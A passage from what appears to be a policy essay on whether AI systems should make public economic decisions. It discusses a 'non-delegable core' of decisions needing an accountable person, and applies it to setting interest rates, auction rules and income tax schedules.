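Engin and colleagues go further and define a "non-delegable core", which covers decisions that determine fundamental rights, use coercive power, have irreversible consequences or require moral judgement that nobody can fully specify in advance. An accountable person must take part in making these decisions, however good the system is. Supervising from a distance or reviewing the result later is not enough.

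Engin and colleagues answer three objections. The first is that people already decide when they write the system's rules. Their reply is that the core consists of cases the rules could not anticipate. The second is that another AI system could review the first, but they argue that this lengthens the chain of review without ending it in a person who can bear responsibility. The third, which they consider the strongest, is that a good system may be more consistent and easier to inspect than a human bureaucracy. They accept this, but argue that it improves the decisions without making anyone answerable for them.

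Engin and colleagues' criteria are very broad when applied to economic policy, since almost every tax is coercive and some people who lose their jobs after a rate rise never recover the lost income. They leave the exact boundary in each field to later work. They also recognise that a human signature may mean little once people routinely defer to a system. Whether a person can really take part depends on the number of decisions. A committee can study eight interest rate proposals a year, but nobody can seriously consider thousands of automated notices a day.

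### Setting an interest rate to a given target

Suppose a legislature has set an inflation target and the weight to give output, and wants an AI system to choose the interest rate. For now, the system should propose a rate and a human committee should still vote on it. Before the system sets the rate without that vote, the government must have a public reason to expect it to make better decisions than the committee.

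Most of the other conditions for delegation hold. The goal is clear, outsiders measure inflation, and the legislature has settled the main trade-off. But independent committees already provide much of the protection from political pressure, and the evidence that an AI system would choose better rates comes from simulations. A committee that votes eight times a year can use the system's advice with little delay.

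The central bank could publish each proposal, with its forecasts, alongside the committee's decision. If the system's forecasts were clearly better over many years, including after large supply shocks, the case for giving it routine decisions would be much stronger. People should still decide in emergencies that the mandate does not cover.

### Setting auction rules

Governments use auctions to sell bonds, timber and radio frequencies. These auctions need rules, such as the lowest acceptable price and whether winners pay their own bid or the next highest. An AI system could set such rules for frequent, small auctions, within limits fixed by law and without approval for each sale. This delegation depends on outsiders being able to check the results against the goal, which they can do quickly for these auctions.

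Suppose the goal is revenue and luck typically moves the price in each sale by 10 percent. The government could assign sales at random to the system's rules or the existing ones. After 200 sales under each, a 2 percent difference in average price would be unlikely to arise by chance. If the system's rules did worse, the government could return to the existing ones for the next sale.

The system should publish its rules before bidding starts and be unable to change them until the sale is over. Otherwise the government would be tempted to raise the minimum price after seeing how much bidders would pay. An auditor should also check whether small companies lose out over many sales, a pattern that can't be seen in a single auction.

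Elected politicians, or officials who answer to them, should approve the rules for a national sale of mobile phone frequencies, because such a sale may happen only once in many years and may determine how many phone companies a country has.

### Setting a tax schedule

An AI system should not set income tax rates, even if its explanations are faithful and its forecasts are excellent, because elected representatives should keep the largest decisions about who gains and who pays.

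The top tax rate given by Saez's formula depends heavily on that choice. The rate was 73 percent in the earlier example, which assumed that society places no value on an extra pound for the highest earners. If society valued that pound half as much as a pound of public revenue, the rate would be 57 percent. Data cannot determine which value is right, and Alesina and Tabellini's model suggests that politicians have an advantage when voters' opinions about such questions change.

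A legislature could choose a value for every income group and have the system calculate the taxes. But most legislators would want to see the taxes before committing to the values, and might then change their minds. The system would be more useful if it produced several tax schedules, with estimates of the revenue and of what each kind of household would pay, for the legislature to amend and vote on.
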